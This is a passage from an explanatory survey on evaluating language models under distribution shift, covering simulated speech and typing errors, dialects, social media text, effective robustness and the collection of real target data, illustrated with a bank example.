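In the casual version, the limit appeared in the middle of a long chain of clauses, and the model applied it to both DVDs together:

1000 − (356 + 135) = 509.

In five other cases, it worked out the intermediate amounts but answered the wrong final question. In three, the rewriting had changed the meaning, but the language model that checked for this missed it, so the "same meaning" column in the table may still overstate the loss slightly.

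The models scored 6 to 7 points lower with voice errors than with keyboard errors on arithmetic and programming, but showed no clear difference on the multiple-choice tests. Hu and colleagues infer that voice errors are harmful mainly when a model has to construct an answer. Another possible reason is that HIVE leaves the answer options unchanged, so a model could sometimes use them to work out what a garbled question means.

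Memorised questions don't explain most of the loss. The six main voice versions lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on GSM8K and by 7.1 points on GSM1k, a newly written test of the same kind. Light additional training did not help. One setting raised Llama's accuracy on casual talk from 57.2 to 58.3 percent but lowered its accuracy on the original questions from 60.9 to 58.0 percent. A gentler setting reduced accuracy on the original questions by less but did not improve it on casual talk.

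### Reasoning and garbled questions

Hu and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on 164 GSM8K questions with its reasoning mode off and on. Turning reasoning on raised its accuracy on the original questions from 78.7 to 88.4 percent. The table compares each altered version with the originals in the same mode.

| Alteration | Reasoning off, points lost | Reasoning on, points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random letter | 7.3 | about 0 |
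| Neighbouring key | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Fillers added | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Casual talk | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Prepared talk | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Compressed speech | 27.0 | 33.5 |

Reasoning seems to help the model recover misspelled words but not missing or badly connected facts. With 164 questions, each answer counts for 0.6 points, so the small differences mean little. The result for typing errors also conflicts with the earlier test by Zhu and colleagues, where wrong keys lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 15 points even with reasoning set to high. One difference is that HIVE never alters digits, so all the amounts in a question stay intact.

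Hu and colleagues offer a more general explanation, which is that an alteration does more harm the more of the original question's tokens it destroys. Across their alterations, the share of surviving tokens correlated at 0.79 with the change in accuracy. Compression left only 52 percent of the tokens intact. But a wrong letter usually destroys a token too, and reasoning largely repaired that damage. It may matter more whether the lost information can still be inferred from the rest of the question.

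A small language model generated the spoken-style wording of these questions, so they contain no real speech, and they include no speech recognition errors. Hu and colleagues also warn against applying the numbers to the much stronger models behind commercial voice assistants. The finding that fillers are only part of the problem is more credible than the exact percentages, partly because the Switchboard experiment, which used real conversations, also found that false starts did more harm than fillers.

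### Recordings and synthetic voices

Züfle, Papi and colleagues (2026) tested recordings of human speech in *Do What I Say*. They wrote instructions for nine tasks, such as translating a text or summarising a meeting, and had 19 people record themselves reading them aloud in 11 languages on their own phones or laptops. The resulting dataset, DOWIS, contains each instruction as text and as a recording with the same words.

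They tested written and spoken instructions on two models that accept audio directly. When translating written text, Qwen2.5-Omni's quality score fell from 81.4 with written instructions to 71.0 with spoken ones, and Phi-4 Multimodal's fell from 77.2 to 47.0. Some other tasks showed almost no difference. Qwen scored 27.9 with written questions about a recording and 27.1 with spoken ones, and it did about equally well with either on tasks with spoken output.

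The wording was identical in both versions, so these differences come from the change from text to sound. Because the speakers read from a script, the comparison doesn't measure the effects of spontaneous phrasing. HIVE, by contrast, changes the phrasing but contains no sound.

DOWIS words its instructions in five styles (basic, formal, informal, short and detailed), with two instructions in each. Averaged over text and speech, Qwen's score for summarising written text was 46.0 with basic instructions and 38.6 with informal ones. Its score for the chapter titles it wrote for a recording was 82.2 with basic instructions, 63.5 with informal ones and 53.4 with short ones. Züfle, Papi and colleagues describe informal and short instructions as consistently the hardest, but there are exceptions. In speech recognition, for example, Qwen made more errors with basic instructions than with informal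 ones.

Style alone may not have caused the large drops. Dividing a recording into chapters requires detailed formatting instructions, and a short version has little room for them. Each style also had only two instructions, so one unlucky wording could have shifted the average a lot.

In *VOCALBENCH-DF*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested models on disfluent audio, but with synthetic voices. They turned 2,300 factual questions into speech and added one kind of disfluency or noise at a time. The table gives accuracy on the disfluent questions divided by accuracy on the fluent ones, so 1 means no loss. The first column is the average over 22 speech models, including GPT-4o-audio. The last column is for a system that transcribes the speech with Whisper and passes the text to GPT-4o.

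| Disfluency | 22 speech models | GPT-4o-audio | Whisper and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fillers | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Pauses | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Repeated sounds and words | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Wrong question, then a correction | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Irrelevant talk after the question | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Irrelevant talk before the question | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Fillers again did less harm than most disruptions to the structure of the speech. Repeating whole words hardly mattered, with an average ratio of 0.95, but repeating a sound from anywhere in a word lowered the average ratio to 0.65. A caller who stutters would experience that loss throughout the call, but it would barely change an average over ordinary callers.

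When irrelevant talk came before the question, the average ratio was 0.48, but each model's ratio was either below 0.3 or above 0.85. Liu and colleagues suggest that the weaker models focus on the early, irrelevant speech. A simpler explanation may be that these models process only the first half-minute of audio. The irrelevant talk lasted about 28 to 54 seconds, so such a model would often miss the question altogether. Most of the weaker models did well when the question came first.

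Liu and colleagues also report a human score of 0.97, but the raters only judged whether the meaning was clear and did not answer the questions. The score confirms that the audio was intelligible, but we can't compare it directly with the models' ratios.

### Social media

On social media, a customer might post "topup STILL not showing smh #bankfail", with an eye-roll emoji at the end. The spelling and capitals are unusual, "smh" abbreviates "shaking my head", and the hashtag joins two words. The emoji conveys an attitude that the words only partly express.

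A common response is to convert such posts into standard English before giving them to the model. In *What to do about bad language on the internet* (2013), Jacob Eisenstein argued against treating this as a general solution. People often choose unusual spellings to express an attitude or to show that they belong to a group, so correcting the spelling can remove part of the meaning. He also questioned whether social media has a single style that researchers could adapt their systems to. A teenager's joke and a newspaper's headline may appear on the same site but have little in common. "Social media" is therefore too vague a description of a target distribution.

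Missing context can also make a message ambiguous. If a customer replies "still nothing" to the bank's earlier post, the correct label depends on whether that post was about a delayed transfer or a new card. The tester has to decide whether to include the rest of the conversation in the input. If the deployed model will receive it, leaving it out of the test makes the model look worse than it is.

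Some of HIVE's alterations resemble features of social media posts. Removing capitals and punctuation lowered accuracy by 4.5 percentage points in programming and 2.2 points on GSM8K, but by only 0.1 points on a multiple-choice test of science and mathematics. Doubling letters, joining words and dropping articles each had smaller effects on average. Recent small models therefore seem to cope fairly well with each of these features on its own. But a real post combines several of them, whereas HIVE applied them separately to exam questions and included no hashtags, emoji or slang.

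If a model is less accurate on social media posts, the tester can find out how much the style contributes by asking people who know the site to write a plain version of each post with the same meaning, then comparing the model's accuracy on the two versions. If they can't agree on a plain version, the style probably carries some of the content.

### Dialect

Dialects differ from standard language in vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation. In Japan's Tsugaru dialect, for example, speakers say "taigi" for something annoying, where standard Japanese has "mendokusai". In *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models*, Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026) tested four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 20 Japanese dialects. They used an existing collection in which speakers had expressed standard sentences in their own dialects, so both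 versions of each sentence had the same content. The models translated both versions into English. The researchers also built a version of each model that takes speech as input.

They define robustness as the score on dialect divided by the score on standard Japanese:

robustness = S_dialect / S_standard.

The ranges below cover the four models and two sets of sentences. BLEU compares the exact words of a translation with those of a reference translation, while BLEURT uses a language model to compare the meanings of the two.

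| Input | Robustness by BLEU | Robustness by BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.73–0.86 | 0.90–0.96 |
| Speech | 0.64–0.78 | 0.88–0.93 |

For text, the loss is 14 to 27 percent by BLEU but only 4 to 10 percent by BLEURT. Some translations of dialect may have kept the meaning while using different words from the reference. Robustness was usually lower for speech than for text, though models and dialects that did relatively well in text also tended to do so in speech.

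A robustness ratio, like a drop in score, can make the worse model look better. On one set of spoken sentences, LLMJP had a robustness of 0.78 and Llama had 0.64, even though Llama had the higher BLEU score on dialect (0.190, against 0.159 for LLMJP). Llama looks less robust because it did much better on standard Japanese, but by BLEU it was still the better choice for speakers of these dialects.

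Two features of the test make the speech results less certain. The collection had recordings only of dialect, not of standard Japanese, so Mizumoto and colleagues used a synthetic voice for the standard sentences. The ratio for speech therefore combines the effect of dialect with the difference between a human and an artificial voice. GPT-4o also produced the reference translations from the standard text, so a translation that kept a nuance found only in the dialect could lose points.

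Painter and colleagues compared three models' scores on GLUE with their scores on VALUE, which rewrites GLUE's inputs with features of African American English. They tested each model before and after further training, first on about 20 million tokens from 18 varieties of English and then with ordinary instruction tuning.

| Model | GLUE before, % | VALUE before, % | GLUE after, % | VALUE after, % |
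|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4 | 56.1 | 64.0 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.9 | 43.2 | 49.3 | 43.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.8 | 52.8 | 50.8 | 43.7 |

Before the extra training, all three models scored 10 to 12 points lower on the dialect version than on the standard one. Afterwards the gap was smaller for every model, but only Qwen had improved much on the dialect version. Llama's gap narrowed mainly because its GLUE score fell. Gemma lost 9 points on the dialect version, and its gap shrank only because it lost even more on the standard one.

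Like HELM's dialect edits, VALUE's text still covers topics chosen by writers of standard English. A score on VALUE is therefore weak evidence of how accurate a model would be on messages written by speakers of African American English.

An average over all users can hide a large loss for speakers of a dialect. If group g makes up a share w_g of the messages and the model's error rate for that group is R_g, the overall error rate is

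R_Q(f) = Σ_g w_g R_g(f).

Suppose 95 percent of the bank's customers write standard English and 5 percent write in a dialect. A model answers 90 percent of the standard messages and 70 percent of the dialect messages correctly, so its overall accuracy is 89 percent. That is only one point below its accuracy on standard messages, although dialect speakers get wrong answers three times as often. If an update raised accuracy on standard messages to 91 percent and lowered it on dialect messages to 60 percent, overall accuracy would rise to about 89.5 percent.

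Reporting each group's score separately would reveal the loss, but only with enough examples. A random sample of 1,000 messages would include about 50 in the dialect, and an accuracy of 70 percent on those 50 would have a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the bank would need to collect extra dialect messages to measure the loss well. Grouping all dialects together can still hide differences between them. In the Japanese study, robustness was particularly low for the Tsugaru and Akita dialects, even in text, and an average over all 20 dialects would understate the loss for their speakers.

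## Whether robustness to one shift predicts robustness to another

The bank can add misspellings to its labelled messages in an afternoon, but it might need weeks to collect and label 500 phone calls. If a model's score on the misspelled messages predicted its score on the calls, the bank wouldn't need to collect the calls, and the choice of target would matter much less. The models that Hu and colleagues tested lost more accuracy on simulated speech than on simulated typing errors, but one score could still predict the other if the same models tend to do best on both tests.

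Better models tend to do better on everything, so scores under two shifts can rise together even if the ability to handle typing errors is unrelated to the ability to handle speech.

### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two by first fitting a trend b across ordinary models, meaning those trained without any special method for robustness. If a model has accuracy x on the reference distribution, b(x) is the accuracy we would expect it to have on the target. Its effective robustness is the difference between its actual and expected accuracy on the target:

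effective robustness = acc_Q(f) − b(acc_P(f)).

In an invented example, the bank has an ordinary model for sorting its messages and two possible replacements. When ordinary models move from written messages to calls, they follow the trend b(x) = 1.1x − 20, in percentage points.

| Model (invented) | Messages, % correct | Calls, % correct | Expected on calls | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
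| Current model | 80 | 68 | 68 | 0 |
| Larger model | 90 | 79 | 79 | 0 |
| Current model with special training | 80 | 74 | 68 | 6 |

The larger model gains 11 points on calls, but only because it is generally more accurate. The special training gains 6 points on calls without improving accuracy on messages, so its accuracy on calls is higher than the trend predicts. The bank should still choose the larger model because it gets more calls right. Effective robustness is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether the special training has an effect that general improvement would not.

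A method can raise effective robustness while making the model less accurate. Suppose another kind of training lowers accuracy to 70 percent on messages and from 68 to 62 percent on calls. For a model with 70 percent accuracy on messages, the trend predicts 57 percent on calls, so effective robustness is 5 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in target accuracy compared with the same model without the method, which here is −6 points.

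A straight line can't fit the whole range, because accuracy can't exceed 100 percent. Researchers usually rescale both accuracies, for example with logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a)), and fit the line to the rescaled values.

### Synthetic and natural shifts in images

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Seven of these were natural shifts, including a newly collected version of the ImageNet test (ImageNetV2), objects in varied scenes, and neighbouring frames from videos. The synthetic shifts included noise, blur, simulated fog and adversarial changes, which are tiny pixel changes computed to mislead the model. They fitted the trend to 78 ordinary models.

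Several training methods gave models high effective robustness to synthetic changes but little or none on ImageNetV2. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated at 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions such as noise and blur, and at −0.05 with robustness to adversarial changes. Training on much more data was the main exception, but it helped only a little. In the best case, it reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points, and one model trained on 300 million images did slightly worse than the trend.

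The correlations are low partly because effective robustness varied little on ImageNetV2, which left few differences for even a good predictor to capture. The largest gain that the paper highlights among accurate models is 2.1 points, so none of the methods helped much there.

Results on other natural shifts were more mixed, and robustness to synthetic changes sometimes carried over. Models trained on adversarial changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames, but those based on a ResNet-50 were 8.5 points less accurate on the frames than the same network without this training. On a set of artistic renditions, one adversarially trained model was 22.7 points more accurate than the trend predicted, compared with 5.7 points for its counterpart without this training.

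Taori and colleagues also found that some single alterations, such as changes in brightness, predicted performance on the newly collected test sets better than others. But models trained on altered brightness gained little on those sets. A score can therefore be a useful predictor even if training to improve it doesn't improve performance on the target distribution.

### Why the scores themselves often line up

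There is also strong evidence that a model's score on one test predicts its score on another. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 image models and compared their accuracy on reference and target tests. They measured how well a straight line fit the results using R², the share of the variation in target scores that the reference scores explain. After they rescaled the scores, R² was 0.997 for a new test built like the original, 0.990 for simulated fog and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Changing the network, the length of training or the amount of training data from the same source changed both scores, but the models usually stayed close to the same line.

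To see how such a line can arise, they analysed a simple case with two classes, each a cloud of normally distributed points around its own centre. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the spread of the points by γ, and it also moves the centres in a random direction. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a linear classifier chosen without any information about the random direction, with many input dimensions,

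Φ⁻¹(acc_Q) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_P).

If α/γ = 0.7, models with 80, 90 and 95 percent accuracy on the reference get about 72, 82 and 88 percent on the target. The reference score predicts the target score almost perfectly, but every model loses 7 or 8 points. A high correlation only means that the models keep roughly the same order and spacing.

The derivation fails if the models' training data contain information about the direction of the shift. This exception matters for large language models because their training data may include transcripts much like those used to test them on speech. The relation can also weaken when noise in the inputs varies differently from the inputs themselves. In the experiments, R² was 0.44 for ordinary random noise and 0.93 for noise with the same pattern of variation as the images.

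These results are compatible with the low correlations for effective robustness. For the bank, we can write a model's two shifted scores as

acc_typing = b₁(acc_P) + e₁

acc_calls = b₂(acc_P) + e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are its effective robustness to typing errors and to speech. Across models of very different quality, b₁ and b₂ vary far more than e₁ and e₂, so the two scores rise together. But then the ordinary test already predicts the score on calls. The misspelled test adds information only if e₁ helps to predict e₂, and on ImageNetV2 the corresponding correlation was weak.

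Another invented example shows what this means for choosing between good models.

| Model (invented) | Original test, % correct | Typing errors, % correct | Calls, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 44 | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 55 | 41 |
| 3 | 70 | 64 | 49 |
| 4 | 80 | 75 | 61 |
| 5 | 90 | 84 | 71 |
| 6 | 91 | 86 | 68 |

The correlation between models' scores on the misspelled test and their scores on calls is 0.99, although every model scores at least 19 points lower on calls than on the original test. Most of the correlation comes from the gap between weak and strong models. A bank would only consider models 5 and 6, and the one that scores higher on the misspelled test scores lower on calls.

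Suppose each model's score on calls is normally distributed around the trend, independently of the other models, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A model whose trend score is 10 points higher than another's will almost certainly do better on calls, but with a 1-point lead it will do better only about 64 percent of the time.

The scatter can be much larger. Miller, Taori and colleagues also trained models to find tumours in images of tissue. Among models that were 95 percent accurate on images from the hospitals in their training data, accuracy on images from a new hospital ranged from about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing, to 95 percent.

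### Choosing better alterations

A more careful choice of alterations might give a better prediction. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) began with 40 ways of altering an image. For each pair, they trained one model on each alteration and measured how much that training helped with the other. They used these results to sort the alterations into six categories, some of which roughly correspond to blurs, colour changes and changes in lighting.

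They then tested 21 other models. The average correlation between a model's losses on two alterations was 0.67 within a category but only 0.10 between categories. So even among synthetic alterations, a model's robustness to one category barely predicted its robustness to another.

They therefore generated 1,000 random selections with three alterations from each category and compared them with two existing benchmarks. ImageNet-C has 15 common alterations, and ImageNet-P measures how often a model's answer flips as an image changes slightly. The table gives the correlation between results on each synthetic test and losses on each natural one.

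| Natural test | Balanced selections | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images that misled earlier models | 0.729 | 0.642 | 0.561 |
| Artistic renditions | 0.707 | 0.565 | 0.437 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.785 | 0.857 | 0.920 |
| Objects in varied scenes | 0.796 | 0.807 | 0.823 |
| Sketches | 0.725 | 0.641 | 0.511 |
| Average | 0.748 | 0.702 | 0.650 |

The balanced selections predicted better on average, and much better for renditions and sketches, but worse for ImageNetV2. The variety of alterations seems to matter more than their number. With six alterations, the average correlation was 0.668 when they came from two categories and 0.716 when they came from all six categories.

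Laugros and colleagues found a correlation of 0.857 between ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2, while Taori's group found 0.24 for nearly the same comparison. The two studies used different models, and Laugros and colleagues also measured the raw drop in accuracy without subtracting a trend. They considered their models' original accuracies comparable, but the networks ranged from a small ResNet-18 to a much larger ResNeXt-101. Better models may lose less accuracy on most tests, so some of the 0.857 probably reflects general model quality.

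The ranking of models can also change with the strength of an alteration. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added increasing amounts of noise to pictures of handwritten digits. For each training method, they averaged the scores of the three models that did best at the fourth of ten noise levels. Among small networks, those trained with CAD averaged 94.1 percent at that level, and those trained with Mixup averaged 93.2 percent. At the sixth level, the CAD networks averaged 58.6 percent and the Mixup networks 69.2 percent. If text models behave similarly, a test with errors in 5 percent of the words may rank models differently from one with errors in 15 percent.

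### Question answering and sentence inference

The largest study of the question in text covers only natural shifts. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested more than 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other datasets, including the four from the SQuAD replication. Most models fine-tuned on SQuAD followed the same trend between performance on SQuAD and performance on the other datasets, whatever their size or architecture. Two robustness methods that slightly disturb a model's inputs during training did not lift models noticeably above this trend. This resembles the result for images, though the study did not check how well these models handled altered questions.

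Models that answered without fine-tuning, with or without worked examples in the prompt, were above the trend, but they were no better on the other datasets. On SQuAD, the best fine-tuned model was more than 10 points ahead of the best model using worked examples, while on the other datasets the two were about equal. Fine-tuning had raised the SQuAD score, which raised the score that the trend predicted for the other datasets. For some GPT models, effective robustness fell as the number of SQuAD training examples rose from 16 to 1,024.

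The trend also differed between datasets. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with search results, improvements on SQuAD brought smaller gains than on other datasets. On DROP, which requires reasoning over several facts, fine-tuned models improved quickly once they scored above 70 on SQuAD. *GLUE-X* (2022) found an overall linear relation across language tasks, but it was extremely weak on two tests of whether sentences are paraphrases.

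Models with nearly the same reference score can also differ widely in text. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) cites an experiment in which researchers trained BERT several times with different random seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The versions were about equally accurate on the usual test but varied widely on HANS, a test that penalises shortcuts based on shared words. (For example, "the bank paid the customer" doesn't imply "the customer paid the bank".)

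Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, come closer to comparing synthetic with natural shifts. They trained models on one dataset and then tried four changes to the training:

- adding other datasets for the same task;
- adding altered copies of the training examples;
- debiasing, which discourages the model from relying on shortcuts in the data;
- filtering out the 90 percent of examples that are easiest to solve with shortcuts.

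They tested every model on altered versions of the original test and on other test sets. The table gives average scores, in percent.

| Training | Inference, altered | Inference, other tests | Questions, altered | Questions, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dataset | 79.7 | 61.7 | 59.5 | 32.9 |
| More datasets | 80.0 | 63.3 | 61.0 | 42.7 |
| Altered copies | 80.0 | 63.1 | 60.5 | 32.4 |
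| Debiasing | 80.1 | 63.4 | 60.6 | 34.3 |
| Filtering | 64.3 | 65.8 | 47.4 | 21.4 |

On sentence inference, filtering gave the best average on the other tests but by far the worst score on altered inputs. This is not clear evidence of a conflict between two kinds of robustness, because the other tests were mostly built to expose particular weaknesses, and none of them simply represents text from a new source. The whole gain from filtering came from the three HANS scores among the ten in the average, while the other seven barely changed on average.

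The question-answering results are more relevant to the bank because the other datasets in that comparison include exam passages, film plots and medical articles. Adding more datasets to the training data raised accuracy on these other datasets by 9.8 points, but raised accuracy on altered questions by only 1.4 points, about the same as on the original test. A tester who looked only at altered questions would have missed most of the benefit. Adding altered copies to the training data raised accuracy on altered questions by 1 point and lowered it on the other datasets by half a point, but differences this small could be due to chance.

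The correlation between the two scores across all five question-answering models is high (0.87), largely because filtering did badly on both, as the weak models do in the invented table. Gokhale and colleagues also report a positive correlation for images of digits when they varied the amount of training data. More data made the models better in general, so this too is weak evidence of a specific link between the two kinds of robustness.

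### Tests of current language models

Training on synthetic changes can help with natural ones when the natural change is small. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, replaced Wikipedia passages in nine question-answering datasets with versions that people had edited, and tested 42 models. Among older BERT-type models, training on synthetic alterations reduced the harm from real edits, sometimes more than training on real edits did. The harm was small even before this training, since no such model lost more than about 1.5 percent of its overall score on either version of SQuAD. The edits also left each passage's topic and style mostly intact, so the bank can learn little from the result about phone calls.

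Taori and colleagues describe a less encouraging result from a 2018 study of translation systems by Belinkov and Bisk, which compared artificial spelling changes with mistakes people had made. Robustness to one carried over to the other only to a limited extent, even though both changed single words.

Recent work on larger models tends to study one kind of shift at a time. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) altered the wording and sentence structure of existing tests. When the wording changed, larger models tended to lose more accuracy than smaller ones on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss) but less on SQuAD (−0.47). One possible reason for the MMLU result is that a small model scoring near chance on a multiple-choice exam has little accuracy to lose. Subtracting a trend would reveal this kind of effect.

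Seegmiller and Preum studied only natural shifts. They trained 81 models on real prompts from one period, group of users or place, and tested them on prompts from another. In each test, they compared the model with one trained on prompts from the target setting, using GPT-4o as the judge. The models trained elsewhere lost 73 percent of these comparisons on average, and 88 percent when the group of users changed. (Losing a comparison means giving the worse answer of two, so these figures aren't drops in accuracy.)

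No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured whether current language models that beat the trend on synthetic alterations also beat it on natural shifts. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) describes the existing evidence as limited even on whether different kinds of corruption share effects. The missing experiment would require many models of similar strength, a common original test, an altered version of that test, and text from several real targets.

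It would also need a reliable trend, which is hard to get if the original test was in some models' training data. Suppose one of the bank's candidates would normally score 80 percent on messages and 68 percent on calls, but has memorised enough of the message test to score 90. The trend in the first example then predicts 79 percent on calls. The model still scores 68, so its effective robustness appears to be −11 points, even though it handles calls as well as an ordinary model of the same real ability.

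## Collecting real examples from the target distribution

A model's score on misspelled messages is weak evidence of how well it will handle phone calls, so a bank that cares about calls has to collect real ones. In HELM, Liang and colleagues mostly avoided testing shifts like the one from messages to calls, because they would have needed test data labelled by domain or group. The bank needs those labels too, along with permission to use the recordings, a record of who called and when, and reason to believe that the model did not see the text in training.

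### Access, consent and privacy

Companies hold most conversations between people and chatbots and rarely publish them. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered people free use of two chatbots in exchange for their conversations. The chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4, were hosted on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and neither required an account. Users agreed to terms on the collection and sharing of their data, then confirmed in a second window that the researchers could publish it. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers collected about a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses.

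Before releasing the examples, the researchers ran software that removed names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and web links. They replaced each IP address with a hash, a code that stays the same for the same address but doesn't reveal it, and kept only the user's country and state.

Consent and redaction both change the distribution. People who refuse to share their conversations are missing, and they may be the ones with the most sensitive questions. If the bank replaced every name and amount in its transcripts with a placeholder, the test couldn't reveal whether the model confuses two payees. The bank could instead run the model on the full transcripts inside its own systems and export only the scores.

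### Labels and information about groups

The people who label the calls need to understand how the callers speak. Even then, they may label what a caller seemed to mean rather than what the caller meant. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* uses EmoBank, a collection of sentences with separate ratings for the emotion the writer intended and the emotion a reader perceived, and the two differ. The bank could ask some callers at the end of the call what they had wanted, and check the labels against their answers.

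Existing labels may cover the wrong cases, which *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) calls the selective labels problem. For example, a lender learns whether applicants repay only if it gives them a loan. Similarly, the bank's staff record an intent only for calls that reach them. Callers who gave up while the automated system was misunderstanding them have no label, so a test built from staff records would leave out many of the hardest calls.

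The bank also has to store the date, region, transcription software and any other detail it may later want to split the results by, because it usually can't recover these from the text.

### How many examples

If a model's accuracy is a, and the bank wants a 95 percent interval of plus or minus m around its estimate, the number of independent examples it needs is about

n = 1.96² · a(1 − a) / m².

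With a = 0.8 and m = 0.02, n is about 1,540, which is manageable for one target. If the bank wants a separate score for each combination of ten domains, five styles and four periods, it needs about 307,000 labelled examples to cover all 200 combinations. At one minute per label, a single annotator would need over 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work.

| Margin, percentage points | Examples per cell | Examples for 200 cells |
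|---|---|---|
| ±2 | 1,540 | 307,000 |
| ±3 | 680 | 137,000 |
| ±5 | 250 | 49,000 |
| ±10 | 60 | 12,000 |

If the bank only needs the overall score, a total of 1,540 examples drawn in the target's proportions is enough. Cells would then average about eight examples each, which is too few to identify those where the model performs poorly.

Rare groups add to the work of finding examples as well as labelling them. If 5 percent of callers speak a dialect, the bank would have to search about 31,000 randomly chosen calls to find 1,540 from dialect speakers. It can instead look for these calls deliberately, for instance by region, and weight them at their true share of 5 percent when it calculates the overall score.

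The formula also assumes that the examples are independent, but repeated calls from one customer are not. With k calls per customer and a correlation r between the model's errors on them, the required number of calls is multiplied by 1 + (k − 1)r. For five calls per customer and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 1.8, so the bank needs about 2,770 calls instead of 1,540.

### Text that the model has already seen

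If some of the test examples were in the model's training data, the model may have memorised the answers. Suppose it gets 70 percent of new examples right but has memorised 20 percent of the test. Its score will then be

0.2 · 100 + 0.8 · 70 = 76 percent.

Contamination of the target test hides a weakness in this way. If the reference test is contaminated instead, the model looks less robust than it is, because the tester measures the drop from an inflated score.

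Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, list such leakage through pretraining as an unresolved problem in testing. The usual check is to search the training data for runs of words that also occur in the test. Seegmiller and Preum note that this finds copies quickly but can miss reworded versions. It also requires access to the training data. Some researchers instead assume that their test data falls outside the models' training distributions, as *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) does for its two out-of-distribution test sets.

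The bank's calls are private, so a model is less likely to have trained on them than on the data most researchers use. The bank can also use calls recorded after the developer finished training the model. If the bank published the test, later models might train on it. WildChat is now a common source of training data, and Zhao and colleagues used it to train their own chatbot. They kept 14,743 conversations out of the public release for a separate benchmark, WildBench.

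### Reusing existing data sets

A cheaper option is to use data that somebody else has already labelled. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argue that earlier researchers chose such data sets by popularity and often ended up with easy shifts. Their benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks, with one training set and three test sets from elsewhere for each. They chose the data sets by three rules:

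- The training set should be large and varied.
- The test sets should come from different sources and have different content from the training set and from each other.
- Among the remaining candidates, the one that causes the largest drop in performance has priority.

One study trained the language model T5-large to classify Amazon reviews as positive, negative or neutral, then tested it on six other collections of text. To measure how similar two collections were, the study used a second model to turn each text into a list of numbers, averaged the lists within each collection, and compared the averages. A collection compared with itself scores 100.

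| Test set | Kind of text | Similarity to Amazon | % correct | In BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Product reviews | 100 | 90.94 | As reference |
| DSC | Product reviews | 86.02 | 95.63 | No |
| DynaSent | Sentences meant to mislead a model | 57.30 | 47.38 | Yes |
| Yelp | Business reviews | 49.22 | 89.25 | No |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 36.67 | 92.69 | No |
| SST | Sentences from film reviews | 33.70 | 75.16 | Yes |
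| SemEval | Tweets | 24.74 | 49.90 | Yes |

The model averaged 75.0 percent on all six candidate test sets but only 57.5 percent on the three in BOSS, so the drop from Amazon is 16 points with all six and 33 with the chosen three. An obvious objection is that choosing test sets because a model fails on them guarantees a poor result.

The rule about difficulty explains only part of the difference. Yuan and colleagues allowed one data set per source and counted DSC and Yelp as product reviews, like Amazon, so both were ruled out. If they had picked IMDb instead of SST for film reviews, the average would have been 63.3 percent, about 6 points higher. IMDb also has no neutral reviews, which probably makes it easier. Including DynaSent mattered more, since its creators had already selected and written sentences to be hard for models.

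Similarity to Amazon predicted difficulty poorly here. DynaSent is more similar to Amazon than Yelp is, but the model got fewer than half the DynaSent sentences right and did almost as well on Yelp as on Amazon.

Choosing hard data can also distort comparisons between models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examined a stricter procedure, in which a model helps to filter out individual easy examples. Filtering with a stronger model lowered every tested model's score. No tested model rose in the ranking when the filter was built on the same pretrained model, so the filtered test can be unfair to models that share the filter's base.

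BOSS selects whole data sets, which should cause less distortion, but the selection may still have affected one of its main findings. Yuan and colleagues report that fine-tuned models did best on the original data, while large language models with worked examples in the prompt did better on the other test sets. They had chosen those test sets partly because a fine-tuned T5 performed poorly on them, so another selection might have shown a smaller advantage for the large models.

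The selection rule makes sense for a benchmark meant to stay difficult for several years, but it doesn't estimate R_Q(f) for any target distribution that a bank or hospital would recognise.

### Who appears in logs of real use

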